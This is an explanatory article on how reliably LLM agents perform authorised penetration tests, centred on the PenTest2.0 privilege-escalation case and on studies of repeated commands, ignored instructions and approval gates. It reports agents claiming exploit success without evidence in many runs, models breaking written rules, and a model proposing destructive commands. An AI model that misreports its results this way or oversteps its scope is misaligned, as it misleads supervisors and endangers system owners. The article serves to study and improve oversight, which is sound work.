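# Reliability of LLM-driven penetration testing: repeated commands, ignored instructions and human approval

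## How does a language model carry out a penetration test?

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. *CHECK penetration testing*, a guidance page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it to a health check at the doctor's. Testers have long used automated tools for parts of the work. Since 2023 some have also used large language models, programs that produce text in response to text. At first the models mostly gave advice. Increasingly they work as agents, which means they are connected to software that runs the commands they write and returns the results.

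Agents can find real weaknesses, but they sometimes repeat a command that has already failed, ignore a written rule, or carry on as if the target had not answered. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve the agent's actions. How much this helps depends on what the person approves and when.

### The test and its limits

A 2008 technical guide to security testing from NIST, the US standards agency, divides a penetration test into four phases. In planning, the testers and the owner agree on the rules, and no testing takes place. In discovery, the testers scan for machines and services and compare what they find with databases of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those vulnerabilities. Discovery and attack form a loop, because a successful attack usually reveals something new to examine. The fourth phase, reporting, runs alongside the other three.

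A penetration test confirms a weakness by exploiting it, whereas a vulnerability scanner only flags that one may exist. Penetration testing is dangerous because testers run real exploits against systems that people are using. NIST warns that this may damage a system or take it out of service. Experienced testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

The scope of a test is the set of machines and actions that the owner has authorised. An action against any other machine or network is out of scope. NIST advises listing the IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network) that are in scope and the machines that testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database too important to risk. If part of the network belongs to another company, that company usually has to consent in writing as well. Many tests also have "rules of engagement", a document that permits the testers to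 do things the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a server.

To depart from the plan, testers need specific permission, normally in writing, from whoever signed the plan or is in command. The tester running the agent therefore usually has no authority to widen the scope, even by approving the agent's suggestion.

Authorisation separates a penetration test from a crime. Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person who uses a computer to gain access that they know is unauthorised faces up to two years in prison. Section 3 sets a maximum of ten years for unauthorised acts committed with intent to impair a computer, or while reckless about impairing one. Under section 3, "causing an act to be done" counts as doing it, which looks broad enough to cover someone who acts through an agent, though the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.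 Security companies therefore want a signature first. NCC Group's *Example authorisation form* requires written authorisation before work starts and has spaces for the client to enter IP addresses, address ranges and web addresses.

### Commands, accounts and root

A shell is a program that takes typed commands and passes them to the operating system. For example, the command `whoami` prints the name of the account that issued it. An agent carries out most of a penetration test through shell commands, which range from single words to whole scripts.

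What a command can do depends on the account that runs it. An ordinary account can read and change its own files and run most programs, but it cannot read other users' private files or reconfigure the machine. On Linux, the administrator's account, called root, can read, alter or delete almost anything. A careless command often fails with a "permission denied" message when an ordinary account runs it, but may succeed when root does.

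Privilege escalation means getting from an ordinary account to a more powerful one by exploiting a weakness, such as a system file that any user can edit. NIST's *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), a bulletin that summarises the longer guide, describes it as a normal part of testing from inside a network, in which testers start with a general user's access and try to gain administrator access. The prototype PenTest2.0 attempts this task, which is convenient for research on agents because success is easy to check (`whoami` prints "root").

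### One turn of an agent

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs other software to run the commands the model writes. This software, called the harness, also builds the model's prompts, keeps its records and applies limits. A turn is one cycle in which the model proposes a command and receives the result. Suppose the task is to list the services on a laboratory machine at 192.0.2.10.

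1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model can see when it chooses a command. It contains the goal, the scope, and the record of earlier commands and their output. On the first turn that record is empty.
2. The model writes a reply that includes a command, here `nmap -sV 192.0.2.10`. Nmap is a common scanning tool. It looks for open ports, the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections, and the option `-sV` makes it identify the software behind each one.
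3. The harness picks the command out of the reply and runs it on the tester's machine. If the harness enforces any limits, this is where they take effect: it can reject an address that is not on the authorised list, or stop and wait for a person.
4. Nmap prints its result. Ports 21, 22 and 80 are open, and behind them are a file-transfer service, a remote-login service and a website. The harness adds this output to the record, and the record goes into the next context.

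On the second turn, the model might propose fetching the website's front page. A run is one complete attempt at a task and consists of many such turns.

The model's only information about the target is the text in its context. If the harness shortens a long scan result and cuts the line about port 80, the model's next proposal will not take the website into account. If the harness records a command but loses its output, the target appears not to have replied. Some behaviour that looks like a fault in the model may therefore be caused by the harness, and someone who sees only the list of commands cannot tell which is responsible.

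A rule in the context, such as "test only 192.0.2.10", changes how likely the model is to make each proposal but doesn't block any of them. A check in step 3 can block a proposal regardless of what the model has written.

### Where a person can stand in the loop

People often describe a system as having "a human in the loop", which covers several quite different arrangements.

| The person's part | What happens to each command |
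|---|---|
| Carries out every command | The model writes it; the person types it in and copies back the output. |
| Approves every command | The harness displays it and runs it only if the person agrees. |
| Approves some commands | The harness runs most commands at once and waits for the person on the rest, for example those that change files. |
| Sets only the goal | The harness runs it at once; the person watches and can interrupt. |
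| Absent | The harness runs it at once; a person may read the record afterwards. |

An approval gate is a point at which the harness waits for a person to allow or refuse an action. The second arrangement has a gate at every command, and the third has one wherever a rule requires it. A person who has only set the goal can still stop the agent, but they have to notice the problem first, and by then the command may have finished.

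*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways of using a model in a penetration test, according to who makes the decisions. In local assistance, the tester runs the test and occasionally asks the model for a command or an explanation. In subtask delegation, the tester hands over one defined job at a time and decides what comes next. In joint decision making, the tester and the model work out the plan through repeated exchanges. In goal-level delegation, the tester supplies the goal, scope and constraints, and the model chooses the directions and carries them out step by step under supervision. Who makes these decisions is separate from who approves the commands. Whether the tester or the model sets the strategy, the tester can read each command before it runs or let them all run unseen.

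Approving also differs from steering, which means telling the agent what to do next. If the agent proposes running the same Nmap scan a second time, a person who clicks "allow" has approved it, while a person who writes "leave the scan and look at the website" has steered. Yu and colleagues separated the two when they classified what testers said to their agents. They counted a message as approving if the tester accepted a proposed action or plan or let existing work continue, and as steering if the tester specified or changed a target, method, priority or next step. Setting a limit or stopping the agent counted as another category, constraining. One message could belong to several categories.

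The distinction between guiding an agent and only approving or refusing its commands affects how to interpret results from a supervised test. If an agent gains root access after a person has told it where to look, the person's expertise contributed to the result, which is therefore poor evidence of what an approval gate does. A refusal without explanation indicates only that the command will not run, so the model may propose another that is just as useless.

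### From PentestGPT to coding agents

The best-known early system put a person at the top of the table above. In *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tested three chatbots, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, on 13 practice machines, which they had divided into 182 sub-tasks. The model received a description of the target and suggested a step. A certified penetration tester carried out the step and reported the result to the model. They repeated this until the model solved the machine or got stuck.

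The testers had orders to add nothing of their own. They ran the model's commands even when they could see that the commands were wrong, though they could adjust one written for an older version of a tool. This was a sensible way to measure the model, but it meant that a person handled every command without, by design, acting as a safeguard.

GPT-4 did best, completing 5 of the 13 machines and 95 of the 182 sub-tasks. The most common cause of failure was that the model lost track of earlier results. To address this, Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT, which splits the work among three sessions of a model. One keeps the overall plan, one turns the next step into exact commands, which the person still types, and one condenses the output of tools. The plan is a task tree, an indented list that marks each job as done, failed, under way or still to do. In one example, a port scan is complete,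 password guessing against the remote-login service has failed, and the website test is still under way. PentestGPT completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. It also solved four of ten live practice machines from the training site HackTheBox, for $131.50 in model fees.

Autonomous prototypes and those that rely on a person to carry out commands appeared at almost the same time. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) dates the first paper in the field to July 2023, a month before PentestGPT, and that paper already included a prototype that attempted privilege escalation on a Linux machine without a person in between. In February 2024, Fang and colleagues published a website-hacking agent that, by Happe and Cito's account, was the first prototype in the field to use function calling, a model's ability to issue a request in a fixed format that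 other software can act on directly. Researchers who adopted it no longer needed to extract commands from free text. By early 2025, prototypes were attacking whole simulated company networks.

More recently, general coding agents, which are built to write and fix software, have begun to compete with the specialised systems. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) points out that tools such as Codex and OpenCode already inspect a target, write code, run commands, look at the output and revise, which is the loop that a website test needs. Testers seem to agree, since 54.1% of the 159 language-model users in Yu and colleagues' 2026 survey mainly used general coding agents, though almost all the survey's responses came from mainland China. These testers are using a harness designed for programming, and its approval rules may not take the scope of a penetration test into account.

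### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable if it can succeed at a task, and reliable if it behaves acceptably every time it tries. Happe and Cito conclude that language models were capable by 2025 but not reliable, because the same system, run repeatedly against the same test network, found different ways in. They also cite an example from code review, in which the researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux kernel's code and ran the same prompt 100 times. Eight runs identified a vulnerability that Heelan had already found by hand.

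Whether 8 successes in 100 runs is good depends on the task. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.08, that is about 57% for ten runs and over 99.9% for a hundred. Someone looking for a bug in a file can tolerate the 92 failures, but on a live network each failed run would have sent a series of real commands to somebody's machines. Happe and Cito add that repeated runs cost money and may expose a covert test.

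Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap more directly in *From Assistant to Agent*. They gave three systems, including PentestGPT, 20 tasks that each named a publicly known vulnerability and asked for proof of having exploited it. Each system tried each task three times with each of two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and the researchers read the records of all 360 runs. The systems reported success in 132 runs, but only 69 of those successes were valid. In the others, the system had, for example, guessed the answer or claimed success without evidence. The best combination of system and model solved half the tasks within three attempts. Both models date from 2025, so current ones probably solve more. The false reports are more troubling, because nearly half of the reported successes would have misled a person supervising the system.

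Happe and Cito use "reliability" mainly to mean consistency of results. The owner of a system under test also needs the agent to stay in scope, take account of errors, and stop when it has nothing useful left to try. Many owners would prefer an agent that stays within its limits and reports finding nothing over one that reaches root after scanning a payroll server on the exclusion list, even though only the latter passes a test of capability.

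The standard for conduct is also much stricter, because one bad command makes the whole run unacceptable. If each turn is acceptable with probability *q* and turns are independent, all *n* turns of a run are acceptable with probability *q*^*n*. A run of 100 turns therefore avoids bad commands about 37% of the time at 99% per turn, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. Independence is doubtful, though, because the agent's context at each turn includes its earlier actions, so one bad turn may well make the next more likely.

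## What happened when an agent was told not to repeat itself?

*PenTest2.0* (Al-Sinani and Mitchell, 2025) reports one agent's rules, costs and logs in enough detail to follow a repetition failure almost command by command. The agent's prompt explicitly prohibited repetition, but in three of the seven configurations tested, the model kept proposing much the same command until it ran out of turns. Al-Sinani and Mitchell attribute this mainly to the model, which was partly at fault, but their logs show that the harness had also given the model false information about what its commands had done.

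### The rules in the prompt

Al-Sinani and Mitchell tested PenTest2.0's privilege escalation on one virtual Linux machine that they had deliberately made vulnerable. The agent started with an ordinary account that could run one text-processing program as root without a password. That program can start other programs, which also run as root, so this well-known weakness is enough to take over the machine. The model, OpenAI's small and cheap gpt-4o-mini, usually tried to exploit it on its first turn.

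Before that turn, the harness ran more than a dozen fixed commands on the target to collect facts such as the account's permissions, and put a summary of them in the prompt. On each turn it sent the model's command to the target over SSH, the usual protocol for working on a remote machine, and searched the output for text that identifies the root account. If it found that text, the run ended. Otherwise it built a new prompt from a summary of the old one and the latest output. Each run was limited to ten turns.

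The prompt had two rules about repetition. The first was "NEVER repeat a command that already succeeded" within the current run. Under the second, if a command failed because of a syntax error or a misconfiguration, the model had to retry a corrected version and not propose "the exact same faulty command again".

Neither rule covers a command that fails for no stated reason. The model can't correct a fault that nobody has identified, and the published rules don't include an instruction to try something else. Al-Sinani and Mitchell describe the prompt as a clear instruction not to repeat earlier commands. That description is broader than these two rules, but the two researchers printed only an excerpt of the prompt.

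The model also had to reply in a fixed format. Each reply included a short reason for its choice, a summary of the target, a history of earlier commands, and separate fields for a non-interactive command and an interactive one, which waits for somebody to type something. The harness could not type, so early versions of PenTest2.0 hung when the model proposed an interactive command, such as one to change a password. Later versions ran only the non-interactive command and left the interactive one for a person to try by hand.

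### Two approvals and a list of forbidden commands

PenTest2.0 asked for a person's approval twice per turn. Before sending a prompt, the harness displayed the text, its estimated cost and its length in tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. Al-Sinani and Mitchell added this step after early tests in which the prompts grew and used up their credit. After the model replied, the harness displayed the proposed command with the model's reason for it and waited for approval again.

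The harness also kept a list of forbidden commands. If a proposed command matched an entry, exactly or by pattern, the harness discarded it before the person saw it and moved on to the next turn, according to Al-Sinani and Mitchell's 2026 survey of the field, *The Rise and Rise of LLM-powered PenTesting Systems*.

They had reason to want such a list, because the model occasionally proposed compressing the machine's entire filesystem, which could slow or crash a target with only 512 MB of memory. They also mention that the model might propose a command that deletes everything on the disk, but they don't report that it did. The published prompt forbids both kinds of command, though they did not rely on that rule alone. They don't say whether the rule was already in place when the model made its dangerous suggestions.

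### Seven configurations

Al-Sinani and Mitchell built four optional aids into the system and tested them in seven combinations.

Chain-of-thought prompting added an instruction to think step by step, first assessing the target, then evaluating the last command and its output, and then deciding. With human hints, a person could add advice to the prompt from turn 2 onwards, and the model had to consider it first. For retrieval, the harness looked up passages in a reference collection and inserted them into the prompt. The collection included GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The task tree was an extended version of PentestGPT's, with a place to list commands to avoid.

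| Aids switched on | Turns used | Did the harness recognise root? | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and hints | 1 | Yes | $0.000533 |
| Hints | 2 | Yes | $0.000662 |
| Chain of thought | 2 | Yes | $0.000918 |
| All four | 2 | Yes | $0.002074 |
| None | 10 | No | $0.003109 |
| Retrieval | 10 | No | $0.003942 |
| Task tree | 10 | No | $0.006237 |

Al-Sinani and Mitchell report that all seven configurations reached root, but the harness did not detect this in the last three. The runs with retrieval and with the task tree ended with the message "Max turns reached without root access", and only a manual check showed that the attack had worked.

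The run with the task tree cost almost twelve times as much as the cheapest run, and the run with no aids cost almost six times as much. All the runs cost less than a cent, so the ratios matter more than the amounts. Elsewhere in the paper, Al-Sinani and Mitchell call the version with all four aids the most expensive and the version with none the least. That is correct per turn ($0.00104 against $0.00031) but wrong per run, because ten short prompts cost more than two long ones. For the target's owner, the extra turns matter more than the money, since each one is another chance to run something harmful.

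### A success that the harness reported as a failure

The model's most frequent command used the text-processing program to open a root shell, which then waited for input. The harness sends one command, waits for it to finish and reads its output. A waiting shell prints nothing that identifies root, so the harness could not detect root access.

Al-Sinani and Mitchell give this as the reason the harness missed the root access, but they say little about the prompt it sent the model next. They print part of a second-turn prompt, from a run with hints, which lists the model's last command with the output "[SSH Error]" and the result "Root Gained: No". The attack had in effect succeeded. The harness had only found no proof of root, so "unknown" would have been accurate.

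The only change needed was to use the same technique to run `id`, which prints the current account's identity and then exits, instead of a shell. When the model proposed that version, the harness detected the expected text and stopped.

In the log of one run with retrieval, the model opened a root shell through the permitted program on turn 1, but the harness falsely recorded "[SSH Error]". On turns 2 to 4, the model tried to do the same through three other programs. Judging by the paper's summary of the account's permissions, it could not run these as root, so all three attempts should have failed. The harness recorded "[SSH Error]" for them as well, so the model could not tell from the output which command had worked.

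From turn 5 to turn 10, the model kept proposing commands that the harness marked as duplicates and skipped. On the last five turns it proposed the command from turn 2, which had probably never worked, instead of the one that had worked. Al-Sinani and Mitchell mention elsewhere that the model sometimes acted as if the account had permissions it lacked, and the repeated command looks like an example of this.

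The duplicate check was also flawed. In the log of a run with no aids, the first command contained a stray quotation mark and the shell returned a syntax error. The model then removed the mark, as the rules required, but the harness labelled the corrected command "identical" to the faulty one. It gave the same label to each later copy, when the model really was repeating itself.

The harness may have run these commands even though it logged them as skipped. The logged reason was that both the command and its output were identical to earlier ones, and the harness could only have compared the outputs by running the command first. "Skipped" may therefore mean that it left the command out of the record. Al-Sinani and Mitchell don't explain how the check worked. If the harness did run the commands, it may have opened another root shell on the target each time.

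### The tenth turn

Al-Sinani and Mitchell also print the model's complete reply on turn 10 of a run with the task tree. In that run, the model first opened a root shell with one shell program and received "[SSH Error]". On turn 2 it proposed the same thing with a different shell program, and it made that proposal nine times in under five minutes.

At turn 10, the model issued its second command for the ninth time, apparently without any record of the previous eight. The history it wrote in that reply contains only the command from turn 1. The model explained that it wanted to see whether a different shell would get around the earlier SSH error, which would be reasonable for a second attempt.

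The model probably gave almost the same answer on turns 2 to 10 because it received almost the same prompt each time. The harness estimated the prompt at 3,658 tokens on turn 1 and 2,632 on each of the next nine turns. If it had been adding the skipped proposals to the context, the prompts should have grown. This evidence is not conclusive, because the harness estimated tokens from the number of words, and two texts of equal length can differ. The harness detected the loop and logged it for people to read, but it seems not to have included that information in the model's prompt.

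The reply's field for updating the task tree counts against this explanation, because there the model listed the command it was proposing and gave "[SSH Error]" as the result. Either it had some record that the command had already failed and proposed it anyway, despite the rule, or it made up a result for a command it treated as new. The field for commands to avoid, which might have broken the loop, is missing from the reply.

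Al-Sinani and Mitchell argue that requiring the model to give a reason for each command makes it less likely to repeat failures blindly. This seems to have worked on turn 7 of what they call a representative run, where the model's output identified unmatched quotation marks as the cause of the previous failure and gave a corrected command that ran `id`. But all seven configurations required a reason, including the three that got stuck, and on turn 10 the model used its reason to defend the repeat. The feedback was also more useful on turn 7, because a message about unmatched quotation marks indicates what to change, while "[SSH Error]" does not.

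### Dividing the blame

Al-Sinani and Mitchell confirmed by hand that the model had reached root on turn 1 both with retrieval and with the task tree. The loop occurred only because the harness failed to recognise the root shell and kept going. If it had stopped on turn 1, the rules against repetition would not have mattered.

But the model had helped cause that mistake. The prompt told it to use the non-interactive field for commands that need no typing, and it put a shell there. In the run with no aids, its stated reason was that the command required no user interaction, which was false.

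The false report does not excuse everything that followed. Connection errors are sometimes temporary, so one retry after "[SSH Error]" is defensible, but eight are not. A human tester who saw the same unexplained error twice would probably run a quick, harmless command, such as `whoami`, to check whether the connection still worked. The model did not try this in any of the three logs, so its output was non-adaptive in that sense, whatever the harness had reported.

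In their 2026 survey, Al-Sinani and Mitchell again attribute the missed root access to interactive shells. They list repetition as a separate limitation and connect it with long sessions, in which prompts grow and the model drifts. That doesn't fit the run with the task tree, where the model had begun to repeat itself by turn 3 even though the prompts shrank after turn 1 and then stayed the same length.

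The model broke explicit instructions, so the case supports Al-Sinani and Mitchell's claim that a written rule is not a reliable control. They also conclude that a person must supervise the agent. That conclusion needs more evidence, because in their design a person already approved every prompt, including those that contained the false report, and every command the harness ran.

### Did reasoning and hints solve the problem?

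Al-Sinani and Mitchell recommend chain-of-thought prompting with human hints as the best balance of speed, cost and success. The table seems to support this, since all four configurations with at least one of these aids recognised root and the other three did not. If the aids made no difference, four successes among the seven configurations would fall on exactly these four only once in 35 times. The pattern is therefore probably not luck, but it has several possible explanations.

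Hints did not contribute to the recommended combination's success, because its only run succeeded on turn 1 and the system did not accept hints until turn 2. It was in practice a second run of chain-of-thought prompting, which Al-Sinani and Mitchell report also reached root on turn 1 in some other runs. The top row of the table shows how much results can vary between runs.

Hints did play a part in the run that had only hints. The printed advice was to use `id` instead of opening a shell, so that the system could verify root automatically. Whoever wrote it already knew what was wrong with the harness and was steering the model around it. This shows that the model could follow good advice, but it doesn't show that someone merely watching would have known what advice to give.

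Chain-of-thought prompting is harder to judge because it involved more than an instruction to think. Al-Sinani and Mitchell describe a file of worked examples, drawn from earlier successful attempts to reach root, that the harness inserted only in this mode. The examples covered how to reason about permissions and failed commands. If any of them used `id`, the model could have copied the solution without reasoning any better. Al-Sinani and Mitchell also call a version without examples the default, so it is unclear which version the model received in the tests.

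The poor results for retrieval and the task tree are equally hard to interpret. The model could already carry out the attack but lacked a way to prove to the harness that it had worked, and Al-Sinani and Mitchell note that the reference collection contained nothing about how to do so. Retrieval might have done better on a machine where the difficulty was finding the weakness.

They also tried only seven of the 16 possible combinations of the four aids, and tested retrieval and the task tree only alone or with everything else switched on. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more informative design for the same task. Its full-factorial test covers every combination of five techniques, so the effect of each can be separated from the effects of the others.

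### How many runs were there?

The paper is unclear about how many times each configuration ran. Al-Sinani and Mitchell write that the version with no aids reached root "in all ten runs", and that with retrieval the harness failed to detect root "in all 10 runs". But in their results table, ten is the number of turns. Their later survey describes a maximum of ten turns per run and doesn't mention a series of ten runs.

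The failure was very consistent if each configuration was run ten times, but a row of the table may rest on a single attempt if "runs" in the paper means "turns". At least one configuration was repeated, because the paper gives two different costs for a ten-turn run with retrieval, $0.003942 and $0.004466. The table probably leaves out the run in which the model corrected its quotation marks on turn 7, since all the successful runs it lists ended by turn 2. If so, the table is a selection from a larger, uncounted set of runs, and "three out of seven" can't be read as the rate at which agents repeat themselves. Measuring that rate would take studies with more runs and more targets.

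The case also involved only one target, and the model recognised the target's weakness almost at once. The attack itself was not the obstacle, so the case is unusually good for isolating the harness's mistake. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to tests in which the agent gets stuck because it has run out of ideas.

The model, gpt-4o-mini, was weak even for its time. Al-Sinani and Mitchell chose it over stronger models because it cost less, and they suggest that GPT-4o might have followed the rules better. By their price list, GPT-4o cost about 17 times as much per token, so all seven runs in the table would have cost roughly 30 cents with GPT-4o. The comparison would have been worth making because it could have separated the model's weaknesses from the harness's.

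The model was superseded long ago. OpenAI deprecated it in October 2026, will shut it down on January 14, 2027, and recommends replacing it with a model from its GPT-6 generation. A current model might well put the right kind of command in the right field, or check the connection after a second "[SSH Error]". But the same harness would still show it "Root Gained: No" after it opened a root shell.

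## How often do agents repeat themselves or ignore feedback?

Agents often repeat themselves, if the models of 2025 are a guide. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu and colleagues read the records of 360 runs and found a repeated mistake in two-thirds of the runs that failed. By a narrower measure, issuing the same command three times in a row, the rate was 12% of attempts for one model and 29% for another. The two results are compatible because the percentage depends on what is counted as repetition.

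### What counts as a repeat?

Identical commands are the easiest kind of repetition to count. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report how government AI safety institutes tested two models on "capture the flag" puzzles, where the agent hunts for a hidden string of text in a practice system. They counted every attempt in which the model called the same tool with the same arguments at least three turns in a row.

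A program can apply this rule to thousands of records, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. Seah and colleagues give the example of a model that typed `HEAD NORTH` three times. That looks like a move in a text game, where going north three times can take the player to three different places. The rule also misses an agent that alternates between two useless commands or changes one character each time.

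In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) gave several early models up to 60 turns to gain root on each of 12 practice machines, and all of them repeated almost identical commands. For example, a model would search for files with the option `-perm u=s` and then search again with `-perm /4000`, which is much the same request in another notation. The paper gives no overall rate of repetition. The nearest figure is for the smallest model, Llama3-8b, which used the file-search program `find` in 369 of its 720 turns, but this is not a count of repeats because some of those searches looked for different things.

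In one case from the same study, repeating a command would have been the right choice. One machine ran a script as root every minute. GPT-4-Turbo altered the script to create a root shell, then tried for a few turns to open that shell, but failed because the minute had not yet passed. It spent its other 35 turns on different ideas and never tried the shell again, although by then it existed. Counting identical commands as errors would have penalised a retry that could have finished the task.

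(These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4-Turbo solved between 33% and 66% of the machines without hints, depending on how the harness managed its memory, and a professional tester with seven years' experience solved 75%. That was one person on 12 machines, so it is a rough comparison at best.)

A broader definition counts repeated strategies. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as repeating itself if it changes the syntax, tool, protocol or hostname but keeps an assumption that has already failed. To adapt, the agent has to do something like revise the assumption, supply a missing prerequisite or gather evidence that could settle the question. For example, an agent that learns a password is wrong and then tries it over two other remote-login protocols has repeated itself twice by this definition, but not at all by the rule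 about identical calls.

The broader definition is closer to what a supervisor cares about, but applying it requires a judgment on each case. Lohrasbi and colleagues used five language models as judges, and the most popular diagnosis of a run sometimes got only two of the five votes. They also analysed only the best run in each setting, so their results can't show how common repetition is.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) uses two counts of repetition. The strict count covers tasks the agent repeats with the same objective. The loose count covers every return to a part of the target the agent has already examined, which would include going back to a login page after finding a password. People then review the cases that appear only in the loose count. This seems the most sensible approach, since the gap between the counts indicates how many cases depend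 on judgement.

An agent can ignore instructions without repeating itself. Llama3-8b, for example, followed the required reply format in only 30% of its turns. In the joint testing exercise, Model E repeated itself more than Model F but followed instructions more often when it failed. With the standard prompt, Model E kept to the task's instructions in roughly 50–70% of its failed attempts, compared with roughly 20–45% for Model F. Seah and colleagues do not name the models. A low repetition rate is therefore not evidence that an agent will respect a written scope.

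### Out of what?

The repetition rate depends as much on the denominator as on the definition of a repeat. Suppose an agent makes ten runs of 20 commands each, and in one failed run it issues the same useless command 12 times in a row. The 11 repeats make up 5.5% of all commands and occur in 10% of runs. If two of the ten runs failed, the repeats occur in 50% of failed runs.

The share of commands is the best guide to wasted effort and unnecessary load on the target. The share of all runs is more useful to a supervisor who wants to know how often the problem will come up. The share of failed runs helps a developer diagnose failures, but people easily mistake it for the share of all runs, which is usually lower.

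Any figure given as a percentage of runs also depends on how long the runs are. For an agent with an independent 2% chance of starting a loop on each turn, 26% of 15-turn runs and 73% of 65-turn runs will contain at least one loop. Failed runs tend to be long. In the joint exercise, they averaged 133 messages with the standard prompt, compared with 28 for successful runs. Some of the repetition in failed runs is therefore due to their length.

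One way to measure how often agents ignore feedback is to count only the moments just after a command has failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) did this with six very small models, which repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of test cases. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the tasks were simulated tool calls and program repair. The 19% is therefore weak evidence about penetration testing, but the same way of counting would suit it well.

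### Identical commands and identical reasoning

Model E repeated itself, meaning it made three identical calls in a row, in 28.9% of its attempts, and Model F did so in 12.4%. Seah and colleagues also compared the reasoning that each model wrote on consecutive turns, and called it stagnant if the Jaccard similarity exceeded 75%. Jaccard similarity is the number of items (typically words) that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. They found stagnant reasoning in 55.3% of Model E's attempts and 3.6% of Model F's.

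Model E therefore looks about twice as repetitive as Model F when measured by repeated commands, and about 15 times as repetitive when measured by stagnant reasoning. In at least 8.8% of its attempts (12.4% minus 3.6%), Model F must have repeated a call exactly without showing stagnant reasoning. A supervisor who read only the model's explanations could have missed the loop in those attempts.

Model E solved more puzzles than Model F. With the standard prompt, it succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on the easier set, compared with 56.5% for Model F, and it was slightly ahead on the harder set too. Model F repeated itself less partly because it often stopped early, which left less time for repetition. It gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts, while Model E did so in less than 10%.

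Persistence did not help Model E much, though, and the owner of a live network might well prefer the agent that gives up. On the harder set, Model E used up its whole text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts, and doubling the allowance brought almost no extra successes.

An agent that varies its commands is not necessarily adapting to feedback. Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.55 to 1.15. The number of different tool calls it made rose by about 142%, but its average score fell by 39%, so many of the new commands were evidently no better than the old ones.

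Problems in the test environment, rather than the models, may have caused some of the repetition. A keyword search found signs of such problems, including timeouts and missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one example of stagnant reasoning, the model wrote that it was giving up because the system did not respond, called the tool for giving up, and did the same on the next turn. This is counted as a loop in the record, although the model had apparently tried to quit.

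### Mistakes that agents repeated within a run

The study by Yu and colleagues is more useful for penetration testing because they read the records themselves and used a broad definition. They marked a run if the agent repeated an action, assumption or strategy that earlier results had shown to be wrong.

The 20 vulnerabilities in the tasks dated from 2014 to 2023 and were mostly in web software. For each one, the agent received the target's address, the vulnerability's catalogue number and a goal, such as returning the contents of a particular file, but not the target's source code. With PentestGPT, a person's only role was to run the commands and return the output. PentestAgent and EnIGMA run their own commands, PentestAgent in a simple loop and EnIGMA with interactive tools that its developers designed for capture-the-flag competitions.

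Of the 360 runs, 69 succeeded and 291 failed. Two of the researchers first labelled the same 60 failed runs independently to develop a list of nine causes of failure. They then labelled all 291, and a third expert helped settle disagreements. A run could have several causes, but each cause counted only once per run.

On the sample of 60, the two researchers agreed 88% of the time about whether a run contained a repeated mistake. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

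κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For repeated mistakes within a run, agreement was 88% and kappa was 0.70, which implies chance agreement of about 60%. Across all nine causes and all 291 runs, average agreement was 85% and average kappa was 0.65. These figures are respectable for a judgement of this kind, but disagreement about repeated mistakes in about one run in eight means that their measured rate could be off by several percentage points.

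Agents repeated a mistake in 194 of the 291 failed runs (66.7%). Yu and colleagues did not label the 69 successful runs, so the share of all 360 runs is uncertain. It is 54% (194 / 360) if no successful run contained a repeated mistake and 73% ((194 + 69) / 360) if every one did.

An agent can repeat a failed action even after clear feedback. The PenTest2.0 case left this in doubt because the harness had given the model false and uninformative errors. EnIGMA, running GPT-4.1, received accurate ones. When it tried to edit a script, the harness returned a message that the changes had not been applied and that it should not run the same failed edit again. Later in the run, it attempted the same edit again.

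Another of EnIGMA's runs went wrong in the opposite way. After several requests timed out, the agent checked the connection, as a human tester might, but then kept checking connections and guessing protocols and never returned to the attack. Yu and colleagues call this drift and found it in 56% of failed runs. Its link with repetition is moderate, though they describe it as particularly strong. Repeated mistakes occurred in 75% of the failed runs with drift, but they were also common in those without it, occurring in 72 of 128 (56%).

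Repetition may not be why these runs failed. In 80.8% of them, the agent recognised the vulnerability but could not construct a working attack. Such an agent may repeat itself because it has nothing better to try, in which case stopping the repetition would save time but not make the attack succeed.

Yu and colleagues separately counted mistakes that an agent repeated from an earlier run of the same task, and found them in 35.7% of failed runs. This figure measures the lack of memory between runs more than any disregard of feedback, because the runs were independent and an agent with no memory of the earlier run could not have known that it was repeating a mistake. The first run of a task also has no earlier run to repeat mistakes from. If a third of the failures were first runs, and the researchers marked only the later run of each pair, the rate among the other failed runs would be about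 54%.

### Did the newer model repeat itself less?

Each of the three systems ran with both GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.1. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages Yu and colleagues report.

| System and model | Failed runs, of 60 | Failed runs with a repeated mistake | Share of failed runs | Minimum share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, GPT-4.1 | 56 | 29 | 51.8% | 48% |
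| PentestGPT, GPT-5.1 | 45 | 37 | 82.2% | 62% |
| PentestAgent, GPT-4.1 | 54 | 41 | 75.9% | 68% |
| PentestAgent, GPT-5.1 | 41 | 16 | 39.0% | 27% |
| EnIGMA, GPT-4.1 | 47 | 40 | 85.1% | 67% |
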